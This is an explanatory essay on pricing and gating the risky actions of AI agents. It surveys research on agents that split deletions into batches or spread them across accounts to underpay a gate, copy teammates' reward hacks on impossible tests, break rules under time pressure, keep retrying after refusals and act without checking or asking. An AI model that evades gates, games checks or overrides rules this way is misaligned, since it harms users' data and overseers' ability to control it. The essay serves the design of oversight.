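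A ban works however wrong the estimate of harm is, as long as somebody has thought of the action and a gate can recognise it. In the original example, there is a nine-in-ten chance that nobody needs the table. Banning the agent from dropping it lowers the net worth of the job by 3 points, because the agent deletes old files for 7 instead of dropping the table for 10. If somebody does need the table, the ban also prevents a loss of 200, so the average gain is 17 points per job.

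An instruction alone may not be enough to enforce a ban. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. A gate doesn't weaken this way, but it may block useful work. To track this, Iyer and Babu count the tasks that fail because the agent never sees a tool it legitimately needs. They also give borderline tools the higher risk level, reasoning that an unnecessary check does less damage than a missing one.

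## How prices are gamed

A price list can cover every harm and still fail if the agent or its operator finds a cheaper way to do the same harm. An agent gains from a lower price if the price enters its score, or if its budget would otherwise run out. It doesn't need to intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well. An operator gains only if the charges cost it something, for example because it pays an insurer for the harm its agents might do. An operator that sets prices purely for its own protection gains nothing by underpaying, although managers within a company may still haggle over charges, as they do over transfer prices.

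### Splitting a deletion into batches

Suppose harm rises steeply with the number of rows deleted, so the gate charges *E*²/100 for deleting *E* rows. Deleting 100 rows at once costs 100. If the gate prices each request separately, deleting the same 100 rows in ten batches of 10 costs 1 per batch, or 10 in total, and deleting them one at a time costs 1 in total.

The repair is to keep a running total and charge each action for the rise it causes. If the agent has already deleted *E* rows and proposes to delete *e* more, then

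charge = Φ(*E* + *e*) − Φ(*E*)

where Φ(*E*) = *E*²/100 is the price of deleting *E* rows from a fresh start. The first batch of 10 still costs 1, but the second costs 3, the third 5 and the tenth 19. The sum is

[Φ(10) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(20) − Φ(10)] + … + [Φ(100) − Φ(90)] = Φ(100) − Φ(0) = 100

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the first and last values in the sum, so the agent pays 100 however it divides the work.

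Chen proves this no-splitting theorem for any Φ that never falls as the total rises. One of its two assumptions is that the gate can measure how much each action adds to the total, attribute that amount to the right account, and update the total before pricing the next action. If two batches arrive together and the gate prices both from the old total, it charges too little for the second.

Second, the running total must capture everything about the agent's earlier actions that affects the expected loss. A count of rows may not do this. Deleting 50 customer records along with their 50 backup copies is much worse than deleting 100 records that all have copies elsewhere, but *E* is 100 in both cases. When the total leaves out something important, an agent may also lower its charges by changing the order of its actions.

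Even when both assumptions hold, an agent may be able to carry out part of a blocked action by splitting it up. With a budget of 50, the gate blocks a single deletion of 100 rows. An agent that works in batches of 10 can delete 70 rows at a total price of 49 before the gate stops it, and a partial deletion may be worse than none.

Chen ran into both problems when testing refunds. Small coupons were free, so ten $50 coupons cost nothing while a single $500 refund was priced at 675. Charging 1.5 times the running total above $50 gave both the same price. But an agent with a budget of 500 could still have issued seven of the coupons, worth $350. Chen therefore added a rule that the gate prices a whole bundle before running any of it. This works if the gate can detect that the ten coupons belong together, which is hard if the agent proposes them one at a time.

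The theorem applies only within one accounting boundary. If two agents with separate totals delete 50 rows each, they pay 25 each, or 50 together, while a single agent deleting all 100 rows would pay 100. Ten agents deleting 10 rows each pay 10 in total, as if there were no running total. Any helper with its own total is enough to lower the price, whereas a helper used to evade an impact penalty has to preserve the first agent's abilities. A new session or a second account has the same effect. Chen suggests defining a boundary by company, time window, type of action and currency. The total could restart from zero when any of these changes, so the contract has to link related accounts and equivalent actions.

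A price curve that flattens out has the opposite fault, because it rewards bunching. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example of agents learning to bunch. Its simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses for income, while a second learning system set their income tax. Without being programmed to, the workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes across tax periods, which reduced the tax they paid.

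Alternating between high and low income saves tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins in a period and 10% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, but one who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 60. Taxing the running total across both periods would remove the difference, because both workers would then pay 60. The simulation was small and is now old, but an agent that learns under a price schedule will still tend to find the schedule's weak spots, even if nobody tells it to look for them.

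### Five ways for an operator to underpay

Chen's June 2026 paper assumes that operators will underpay an insurer whenever the contract lets them. It lists five ways they could underpay and proposes a contract clause to counter each.

| What the operator does | What the contract does about it |
|---|---|
| Splits an action into smaller ones within one account | Charges the rise in a running total |
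| Chooses the safe default after seeing the price | Fixes the safe defaults in advance |
| Spreads actions over several accounts, sessions or helper agents | Adds up everything under common control |
| Uses a model whose requests the gate often can't read | Charges for the most expensive plausible reading, plus a fee |
| Declares a reliable model but deploys a less reliable one | Imposes a penalty large enough to cancel the expected gain |

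The paper illustrates the third with a customer-service agent. Each account can refund up to $100 for free, and the charge is half of anything above that. A single $1,000 refund would cost $450, but ten $100 refunds through ten accounts would cost nothing. Chen's clause adds the ten accounts together and charges half the total, or $500.

This clause also affects honest operators. A shop whose agent refunds $100 to each of ten unrelated customers now pays $500 for refunds that used to be free. Keeping one $100 allowance for the combined total would reduce the charge to $450 and still leave nothing to gain from extra accounts. The clause works only if the insurer can trace every account to its owner, which the proof assumes.

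The fourth way is less obvious. An agent sends its proposals as structured text, and if a proposal is malformed, the gate can't tell what it means. Nothing runs, so the log shows no harm and the model looks safe. Chen argues that a contract shouldn't treat such failures as free safe behaviour. Let *V* be the value of a successful action to the operator, μ the average charge for one, and *C* what a failed request costs the operator in delay and lost work. A successful action is worth *V* − μ and a failed one −*C*, so the operator prefers failures if

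μ > *V* + *C*

In the database tests, μ was about 7,131. Chen gives an example with *V* = 1,350 and *C* = 500. Each successful action then leaves the operator 5,781 worse off (7,131 − 1,350), while each failure leaves it only 500 worse off. A fee of about 5,280 per failure would remove the advantage of failing.

Models differ in how often they send malformed requests. Kimi-K2.5 sent them in all six runs of a pilot, and its failure rate was about 36% in a later set of 25 runs. GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 had no such failures. There is no sign that any operator has chosen a model for this reason.

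The same figures suggest that setting the charge equal to the actual loss would be a simpler fix than adding a fee for failures. The average charge for a destructive action was 7,131, about five times the actual loss of 1,350. A charge equal to the loss would have been below *V* + *C* = 1,850, so the operator would have had no reason to prefer failures. At 7,131, an operator in this example would do best not to use the agent at all. Most of the incentive to prefer failures therefore comes from overpricing, which a fee for failures does not correct.

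A request can also be readable but ambiguous. Suppose it could mean either issuing a $400 refund, which carries a charge of $200, or emailing an invoice, which carries a charge of $400. The gate sets aside the higher charge, $400, because otherwise a vague request could be cheaper than a clear one.

For the fifth way, suppose the insurer charges 50% of refunds for a reliable model and 70% for a less reliable one. On $1,000 of refunds, declaring the wrong model saves $200. If the insurer detects this 30% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $200/0.3, or about $667. In general,

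penalty ≥ gain from misreporting / probability of detection

At a detection rate of 1%, the penalty would have to be $20,000. If the insurer can never detect the switch, no penalty is enough, so Chen has to assume that every profitable lie has some chance of being detected.

Chen proves that honest behaviour is at least as profitable as any combination of the five tactics, provided that all the clauses are in place and each operator keeps to one model. The proof doesn't cover a sixth tactic, in which the operator chooses the sample of actions that the insurer uses to set the safety margin on its estimates. An unrepresentative sample could make the margin too small, so Chen suggests that the insurer draw a separate sample of its own. The proof also covers only payments, and an operator who pays every charge in full can still run an agent that does a lot of damage.

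A gate can also underprice an action by putting it in the wrong category. In Chen's stress tests, an early version treated a command to drop a table as a generic outside commitment when it arrived through a general-purpose database tool. The gate charged 230 instead of 1,000, which fit within the budget. The corrected version checks the command itself before choosing a category, but Chen tested this only on a fixed set of database commands.

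### Ethereum's underpriced operations

Chen's operators are hypothetical, but real users have looked for bargains on Ethereum for years. Ethereum is a public network where anyone can pay to run small programs, and many computers repeat every step to check the result. Each operation has a price in units called gas, and each block of transactions has a gas limit. The network uses both the prices and this budget to protect its computers from overload.

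In September 2016, attackers slowed the Ethereum network while paying the listed price and staying within the limit. They used an operation that was priced far too low. It looked up the size of another program, which required each computer on the network to fetch data from its disk. *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016), written by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin on the day of the attack, reports that the attack caused about 50,000 disk fetches and that blocks could take 20 to 60 seconds to check. The network created new blocks at one-third to one-half of its usual rate.

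In October, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) advised a temporary cut in the gas limit and scheduled higher prices for several operations. It also planned a second upgrade to remove empty accounts left by the attacks, since new prices couldn't undo past damage. That month, Buterin (2016) proposed in *EIP-160*, a numbered proposal for changing Ethereum, to raise part of the price of calculating powers from 10 to 50 gas per byte. Benchmarks had suggested that the operation was underpriced by a factor of about four to eight.

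The new prices became outdated as the network stored more data and each lookup took longer. Swende and Szilagyi (2021) disclosed in *Dodging a bullet* that the problem had never fully gone away. In October 2019, researchers showed that 10 million gas spent on the lookup from the 2016 attack could still occupy a computer for 38 to 50 seconds, depending on its software. Two months later, an upgrade raised the price of reading a stored value from 200 to 800 gas. Another upgrade, in April 2021, raised prices only for data that a transaction hadn't already accessed. Ordinary costs rose by less than 1%, and the attack became about five times less effective.

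A new way of storing the data made lookups faster and reduced the attack's effect by a factor of ten. This engineering change helped more than better pricing did, and a recycle bin might likewise help more than better pricing in the case of the disk-space agent.

Ethereum's developers also considered an extra charge for lookups that found nothing. They abandoned it, according to Swende and Szilagyi, because a failed lookup could be detected only by doing the work, and by then the program might not have enough gas left to pay. A gate that charged an agent for actual losses afterwards would have the same weakness. An agent with 5 units left could do 200 units of damage and pay only 5. Charging a cautious estimate in advance avoids this, as long as the estimate is high enough.

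These errors were about computing time, which anyone can measure with a benchmark. Errors about expected harm are likely to be larger and last longer. But Ethereum is open to anonymous attackers, while a company's own agents have no comparable motive to exploit such errors unless their training gives them one.

### Refunds that paid for clutter

Ethereum also tried paying users to reduce stored data. A program that cleared data it no longer needed received a gas refund, which could cover up to half of a transaction's cost. But the refund also gave users a reason to store worthless data. *EIP-3529* (Buterin and Swende, 2021) describes how they stored it when gas was cheap and cleared it for the refund when gas was expensive. A scheme called GasToken was built on this practice.

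The refunds weakened the budget as well. Refunded gas made room for more transactions, so a block could use almost twice its official limit.

Buterin and Swende's remedy was to cut the refund for clearing a storage slot from 15,000 gas to 4,800, and the maximum refund from half of a transaction's gas to a fifth. A program must pay at least 4,800 gas to read and change a slot for the first time in a transaction, so nobody can get more gas out of a slot than they put in.

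Later proposals go further. The current draft of *EIP-3298* (Buterin, Swende and Brouwer, 2021) concludes that the incentive to clean up "has not worked in practice" and would keep only refunds that reverse a charge from the same transaction. *Overclocking Blocks with Gas Refunds (EIP-7778)* recommends letting users keep their refunds but not subtracting them from a block's gas total. With a 20% refund, a transaction that uses 45 million gas costs its user 36 million, but the computers still do 45 million gas worth of work.

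An operator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the disk-space agent receives 2 units of harm budget for every backup it makes. It could make ten pointless backups and use the 20 units to drop a table. Chen's rule that the charge never falls below zero prevents this, but it also gives the agent no credit for useful precautions. As a compromise, the operator could refund a charge only when the agent reverses the action that incurred it, for example by restoring a deleted file before anyone needs it.

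### What agents do after a refusal

An agent may keep trying after a gate blocks one of its actions. In the live database test, Chen counted how many more priced actions each model proposed after the gate first blocked one. The table gives averages over five runs, with a budget of 500.

| Model | Retiring a table that was still needed | Clearing out stale rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |
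| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so an operator couldn't simply choose the model that gives up most easily. With five runs each, the smaller differences may be due to chance. The count also treats all priced proposals alike, so a model that switched to a less harmful action would score the same as one that reworded its original request.

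None of these attempts succeeded, because the prices were more than eleven times the budget. Persistence matters more when prices are close to the budget, since every new proposal is another chance for the estimator to make a mistake. If it underprices one request in twenty, and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three requests gets at least one through about 14% of the time. Passing refusals to a person also creates work for that person. When Chen's gate did this for the table task, it sent the person an average of 1.8 to 3.0 requests per run, depending on the model.

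A refusal may also fail to deter other agents that see it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, so no correct solution could pass. Vaid told the agents not to use special tricks to pass the test and to report an impossible task instead. In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code.

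When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejection reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Another experiment came closest to using a price. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

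Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. Any cheat in the record, even a rejected one, also shows other agents how to cheat. The second explanation is more worrying for a gate, because a shared log of refused actions could give other agents ideas they wouldn't have had.

The experiments don't show that charges fail to deter cheating, because the agents faced no charge for their own cheating and honest work could never pass the tests. Most of the experiments also used only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. But without testing the model in question, an operator shouldn't assume that a refusal or a penalty for one agent will discourage the rest.

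Warnings worked better when they came early. When the cheat had no label, a message from an honest teammate naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. A gate could similarly keep refused requests in a log that only people can read, and tell other agents which rule applies and what to do instead.

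## Charging for thinking and checking

An agent can avoid many refusals by checking whether anyone still needs the data before it proposes a deletion. Checking takes computation and sometimes a colleague's time, so an operator may want to charge for it too. But charging for checks can increase harm, because an agent that skips them to avoid the charge may delete data it would otherwise have kept.

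Metareasoning is deciding how much to think or check before acting. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision, like an action in the world. Their program for the board game Othello chose the search steps most likely to improve its next move. It soundly beat a program that used a standard search and scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

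### What a check is worth

A computation is worth doing if the expected improvement in the chosen action exceeds its cost. In symbols, the value of a computation *c* is

VOC(*c*) = E[max over *a* of *U*(*a*) after *c*] − max over *a* of *U*(*a*) before *c* − cost(*c*)

where *U*(*a*) is how good the agent expects action *a* to be, and E averages over the results that *c* might produce. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a student's notes on Russell and Wefald's later book, describes the ideal procedure. The agent keeps doing the computation with the highest value until every value is negative, and then it acts. A computation that can't change the agent's choice has no benefit, only a cost.

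Suppose the disk-space agent can delete a set of files for 9 points or leave them alone for 0. There is a one-in-ten chance that somebody needs the files, in which case deleting them does 40 points of harm. Deleting without checking is worth 9 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points on average. If the agent first runs a check that is always right, it deletes the files only when nobody needs them, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points on average. The check therefore adds 3.1 points, and the agent should run it if the charge for it is less than 3.1.

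This assumes that the agent's score includes the full harm. If the charge for deleting files that somebody needs is only 4, deleting them still scores 5, so the agent deletes them whatever the check reveals and gains nothing from checking.

| Charge for deleting files that somebody needs | Score without a check | Score with a free check | Worth of the check to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0 |
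| 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 7 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| 40 (the true harm) | 5 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 80 | 1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

An operator therefore has to set the price of checking and the price of harm together. If a check actually costs 2, an agent charged the full 40 for harm runs it, and the company gets 6.1 per job. If the charge for harm is 20, the agent skips the check and the company gets 5 per job. The operator could fix this by lowering the price of a check to 1. But when the charge for harm is 9 or less, even a free check doesn't help, because the agent would ignore the result.

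A gate can cause the same failure even if its estimates are right on average. The expected harm of deleting the files is 4. If the gate charges 4 whatever the agent has found out, deleting always scores 5 and checking is again pointless. The gate has to set a new price after the check, 40 if somebody needs the files and 0 if nobody does. Chen's scheme allows this, since each price depends on the current data and the history of the run, but the estimator has to use what the check found. It should also get the result from the checking tool, because the agent gains by reporting that nobody needs the files.

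The value of a check also depends on the agent's other options. If the agent could archive the files for 6 points, the check would be worth 2.7 instead of 3.1, because the agent would already have a decent one that does no harm.

### When one check isn't enough

The exact value of a check depends on all the further checks that might follow it, so calculating it is usually impractical. Russell and Wefald instead valued each computation as if it were the last one before acting. They also showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general.

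Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) explain in *Selecting Computations* that an agent using this shortcut tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. Suppose the perfect check isn't available, but the agent can search the access logs and the list of scheduled jobs. Each search flags every file that somebody needs, but also flags half of the files that nobody needs, independently of the other search.

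After one flag, the chance that somebody needs the files rises from 10% to 18%. Deleting them is still worth 1.7, so the agent would delete them. After two flags the chance is 31%, deleting is worth −3.3, and the agent would keep the files. Neither search is worth anything alone, because one result can't change the decision, but together they are worth about 1.08. An agent that looks only one step ahead will therefore delete the files without searching, even if each search costs very little.

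The operator could fix this by combining both searches into one tool. If the tool cost 1, a one-step agent would use it, because a single call could now change its decision.

Hay and colleagues prove that the shortcut never leads to too much checking: whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, so does the best possible rule. They also prove that the best rule's expected number of computations is at most

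value of perfect information / cost of one computation

In the file example, perfect information is worth 3.1, so if each search costs 0.5, the best agent would make at most 6.2 searches on average, however many were available. Doubling the price halves this limit. If the charge for harm is only 4, the best agent would not search at all.

An agent can lose a lot by looking only one step ahead. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) tested a task in which an agent paid for observations before predicting one of two outcomes. They trained a rule that used both the value of one more observation and the value of perfect information. Where the best policy involved more than one observation, this rule scored between 7% and 36% better than the one-step rule. They give the example of an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One simulation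 may not give enough confidence to call off the evacuation, but two or more could.

All of this assumes that thinking does no harm beyond its cost, because the agent can ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for language-model agents. One likely reason is that a model can't easily disregard a bad argument it has already written down. The paper also finds that high uncertainty predicts a benefit from extra computation in some situations and the opposite in others, and that how often each occurs depends on the task and the model. An operator therefore can't rely on a general rule that an uncertain agent should think longer.

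### Training models to think less

Developers already charge language models for thinking, usually to save money. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward for training:

reward = log P(correct answer, with reasoning) − log P(correct answer, without it) − γ × length of the reasoning

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helps, and γ is the price per token. The researchers had the model write four chains of reasoning per question, kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them and repeated the process.

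The tests used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic. Compared with STaR, a similar method without a charge for length, the smaller model wrote 23% fewer tokens and the larger one 32% fewer. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.1% against 47.4% for the smaller model and 63.5% against 61.9% for the larger one. The models also wrote less on easier questions, with the smaller one writing up to half as much on easy questions as on hard ones.

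This is good evidence that a charge can remove wasted reasoning, but De Sabbata and colleagues measured only accuracy and length, on quiz questions where a wrong answer does no harm. Reasoning raises their reward only if it makes the correct answer more likely. If the "correct answer" for the disk-space agent is a server with more free space, any reasoning about who might need a table only lowers the reward. Training with this reward could therefore remove the reasoning that would have prevented harm, unless the reward also accounted for harm.

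The more recent *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives the agent more control over its computation by adding an explicit step in which it decides what work to do next. This step improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. Agents with the step used more of their budget and judged their own work more reliably than agents without it. The reported gains are in task performance, not side effects, although an agent that judges its own work better could presumably notice a mistake before acting on it.

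### Agents that can see their budget

An operator can also tell an agent how much of its budget is left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. After every tool call, a small program called Budget Tracker showed the agent how many calls of each kind it had used and how many remained. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find.

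| Agent | Budget for each tool | Correct answers | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| Without the tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| With the tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

With a budget of 10, the agent that could see its balance did about as well as the other agent did with a budget of 100, at 31% lower cost. When both had a budget of 10, it opened nearly twice as many pages as the other agent. So drawing attention to a budget doesn't necessarily make an agent check less. This agent had no other use for the calls, and the tracker included an instruction to make the best use of them. A price on every call would instead give the agent a reason to make fewer calls.

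Liu and colleagues' main results cover accuracy and cost. The agent could do little damage in those tests because its two tools only searched for and read web pages. Their more elaborate system also checks each proposed answer against the conditions in the question. If it can't verify some of them, it investigates further when the budget allows and otherwise tries another approach. The worst result for a search question is a wrong answer, but an agent deciding whether to delete files would need a rule to leave them alone when its budget runs out.

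*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes agents that had to collect keys and reach a door on a grid while seeing only the squares around them. They could scan a wider area or reveal hidden squares, but both used up energy, and low energy made their other actions more likely to fail.

Some models gathered too little information and others too much. The strongest models did most of their scanning in the first few steps and then nearly stopped, even though the environment's rules changed every 25 steps. GPT-5 mini took the fewest steps, but on the smallest grid it succeeded in only 34% of games, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2. On the largest grid it did slightly better than GPT-5.2 (30% against 26%). The study measured success, score and number of steps, so it didn't cover harm to others. Scanning used energy in all the main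 games, so the results can't show how the agents would have behaved if it hadn't.

### Does pressure make agents skip safeguards?

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) comes closer to measuring the danger. It lists tight time limits and step budgets among the pressures that could lead an agent to skip safety checks. In its experiments, agents pursued goals that conflicted with strict rules they had to follow. For example, a user urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but the rules forbade flying and the fastest train would arrive five hours late.

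| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o followed fewer rules under pressure and achieved its goal more often, as one would expect if it was breaking rules to reach the goal. Gemini did worse on both measures. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting didn't help, and its rate of following rules still fell to 52.9%. Extra thinking apparently doesn't prevent violations if the model uses it to justify an exception.

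These results don't show what a price on checking would do, because the high-pressure tests combined urgency with conflicting rules and sometimes impossible tasks. A direct test would give the same agent the same jobs with and without a charge for checking, then count the checks it skipped and measure the harm that followed. It would also vary the charge for harm, since the file example suggests that an agent may skip even free checks if that charge is too low.

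Jiang and Tang also tried separating the part of the agent that plans from the signals that created the pressure. This reduced the fall in Gemini's rule-following from 22.4 percentage points to 12.5, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6. An operator could similarly hide the remaining budget from the part of the agent that decides whether a check is necessary. But the agent would then lose the information that made Liu and colleagues' agents search more effectively.

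### The price of asking a question

Sometimes the easiest check is to ask the user. In SABENCH, the office benchmark from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents changed something before asking in 192 of 495 runs on ambiguous requests, or 38.8%. The rate was 10.6% when the item stood alone, 62.2% when related items were spread across email, calendar and tickets, and 76.1% when the item belonged to a thread or a series, such as a weekly meeting. Across models, the rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

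SABENCH didn't charge for questions, and its results can't show why the models guessed. But the agents asked a suitable question in 281 of the 495 runs, and a charge would give them a reason to stop asking. Suppose an agent is 90% sure which of Alice's two emails the user means. Forwarding the right one earns 5 points, while forwarding the wrong one earns nothing and does 20 points of harm. Guessing is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points, so asking first, which earns the full 5, is worth 2.5 more. If the agent's score leaves out the harm, guessing scores 4.5 and asking adds only 0.5. A charge of 1 point per question would then be enough to make the agent guess.

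A developer can impose such a charge without meaning to. SABENCH doesn't simulate the user's reply, so an agent that stops to ask about a clear request fails to meet the goal. This is reasonable in a benchmark that reports goals and violations separately. But if a developer trained an agent only on goals met in runs like these, the agent would lose the whole reward for a task whenever it stopped to ask about a clear request. Goals met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points when researchers told the models to confirm before acting, but the fall would probably be smaller in an office where people answer.

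However, questions can interrupt users needlessly. On clear requests, the share of runs that ended in an unnecessary question ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3 Flash also guessed on 40% of the ambiguous requests, twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. People don't always agree about when to ask, either. Outside annotators reached a clear majority on 13 requests that the benchmark treats as ambiguous, and the majority thought a question was necessary for 10 of them.

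### Making checks free

The simplest remedy is to charge nothing for reading, checking or asking. In the file example, the agent then checks whenever the charge for harm is above 9, even if that charge is well below the true value of 40. This makes the system much less sensitive to errors in the charge for harm. Chen's scheme already charges nothing for reading. For outside commitments, the safe default is to ask a person, so asking has no price either.

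But free checks can still harm other people. An agent could search every colleague's mailbox for mentions of an old table. Nothing on the server would change, so a price based on lost data would be zero, but the colleagues might well object. Chen gives reading a separate budget so that operators can review privacy and confidentiality, and leaves how to price privacy to future work.

Checking can also have side effects. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies metareasoning to agents that operate a computer through its screen, points out that an agent may have to act on its surroundings to observe them. A single tool call may both return information and click on something. For instance, opening a message may mark it as read, and following a link may confirm a subscription. A gate should therefore decide whether a call is free based on what the call does, not on whether the agent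 describes it as a check.

Waiting for an answer may also do damage. If the server is likely to run out of space before a colleague replies, and the delay costs 4 points on average, the agent shouldn't ask a question worth only 3.1 points, but an agent that treats questions as free will ask it anyway.

Human attention is probably the scarcest resource. In Chen's live test, the gate passed up to three requests per run to a person when the agent kept proposing to drop a table. An operator with 200 such runs a day could get 600 requests, which would take 20 hours to review at two minutes each. A reviewer with that many requests may start approving them without reading, so unnecessary requests make the necessary ones less useful.

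Some checks don't need a person. In a smaller SABENCH test, researchers told three models to list every change they intended to make before making any. This lowered the share of goals met by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the rate of unauthorised changes showed a statistically clear drop for only one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, from 24.3% to 13.0%.

A reasonable compromise is to give the agent a separate allowance that it can spend only on checks. It then saves nothing by skipping a check, and the cap on the allowance still prevents endless loops of reading and asking people questions. Paying the agent for each check would encourage pointless checks, just as Ethereum's refunds encouraged pointless storage. For an action that is often harmful, such as dropping a table, the gate could run the check itself every time.

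### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

Even a free check prevents harm only if the agent acts on the result. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky in a simulated environment. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important.

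The researchers tested each model in three ways. First, they briefly described the situation and asked the model whether the action was risky. Second, they showed it the full record of the agent's actions and asked the same question. Third, they put it in the agent's position just before the risky action and let it continue.

| Test | Share of cases passed |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk in a short description | Over 98% |
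| Recognise the risk in a full record | 60.3–88.4% |
| Continue the task safely | 4.8–25.6% |

The gap is large, but these figures don't measure how often agents behave unsafely in ordinary work. The researchers chose cases in which agents had already gone wrong, and a model passed the last test only if another model gave it the highest safety score. Every case was also risky, so a model inclined to answer "yes" would do well on the first two tests. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

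Tang and colleagues found no sign that more capable models had a smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it acts, continued safely in only 15.6% of cases. When the instructions included safety guidelines, its rate rose to 69.2%, the highest of the eight models in that comparison. More thinking seems to help only if the agent has a reason to think about the risk, so allowing more computation may do little by itself.

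A separate check by the same model worked better still. The agent proposed an action, one copy of the model summarised the situation in general terms, and another copy criticised the proposal and sent it back if it seemed risky. Across the eight models, the average share of safe continuations rose from 14% to 69%. The second copy had no information that the agent lacked, so the improvement came from asking about the risk separately and requiring the agent to respond. This is a reason to put the check in a gate, where the agent can't skip it to avoid the charge.

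### Letting the agent stop

An agent that has recognised a risk also needs an acceptable alternative to taking it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents the option of quitting. They tested 12 model configurations on 144 simulated tasks, such as those involving bank transfers or door locks, with incomplete instructions and potentially serious consequences. Another model rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

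In one version, the instructions told the agent it could quit, and safety improved by 0.17 points on average. In another, they told the agent it must quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely. Safety improved by 0.40 points, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

| Model | Safety before | Safety with instructions to quit | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness with instructions to quit | Tasks quit |
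|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 2% |

Claude 4 Sonnet remained about as helpful even though it quit 72% of its tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway, and the low scores before the change support this. The tasks were also designed to be unusually risky. GPT-5's safety improved less, but it abandoned far fewer tasks. Its result may be more relevant to everyday work, because an agent that abandoned most ordinary office requests would be useless.

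If the score gives nothing for quitting, an agent that stops gives up the whole value of the task. If the score also leaves out most of the harm, the agent will nearly always do better by continuing. The operator could give some credit for stopping, but too much would discourage useful work. In the file example, deleting without checking is worth 5 points. Checking first takes 2 points off the score but still raises the total to 6.1. If stopping earned 7 points, the agent would stop instead of checking or deleting.
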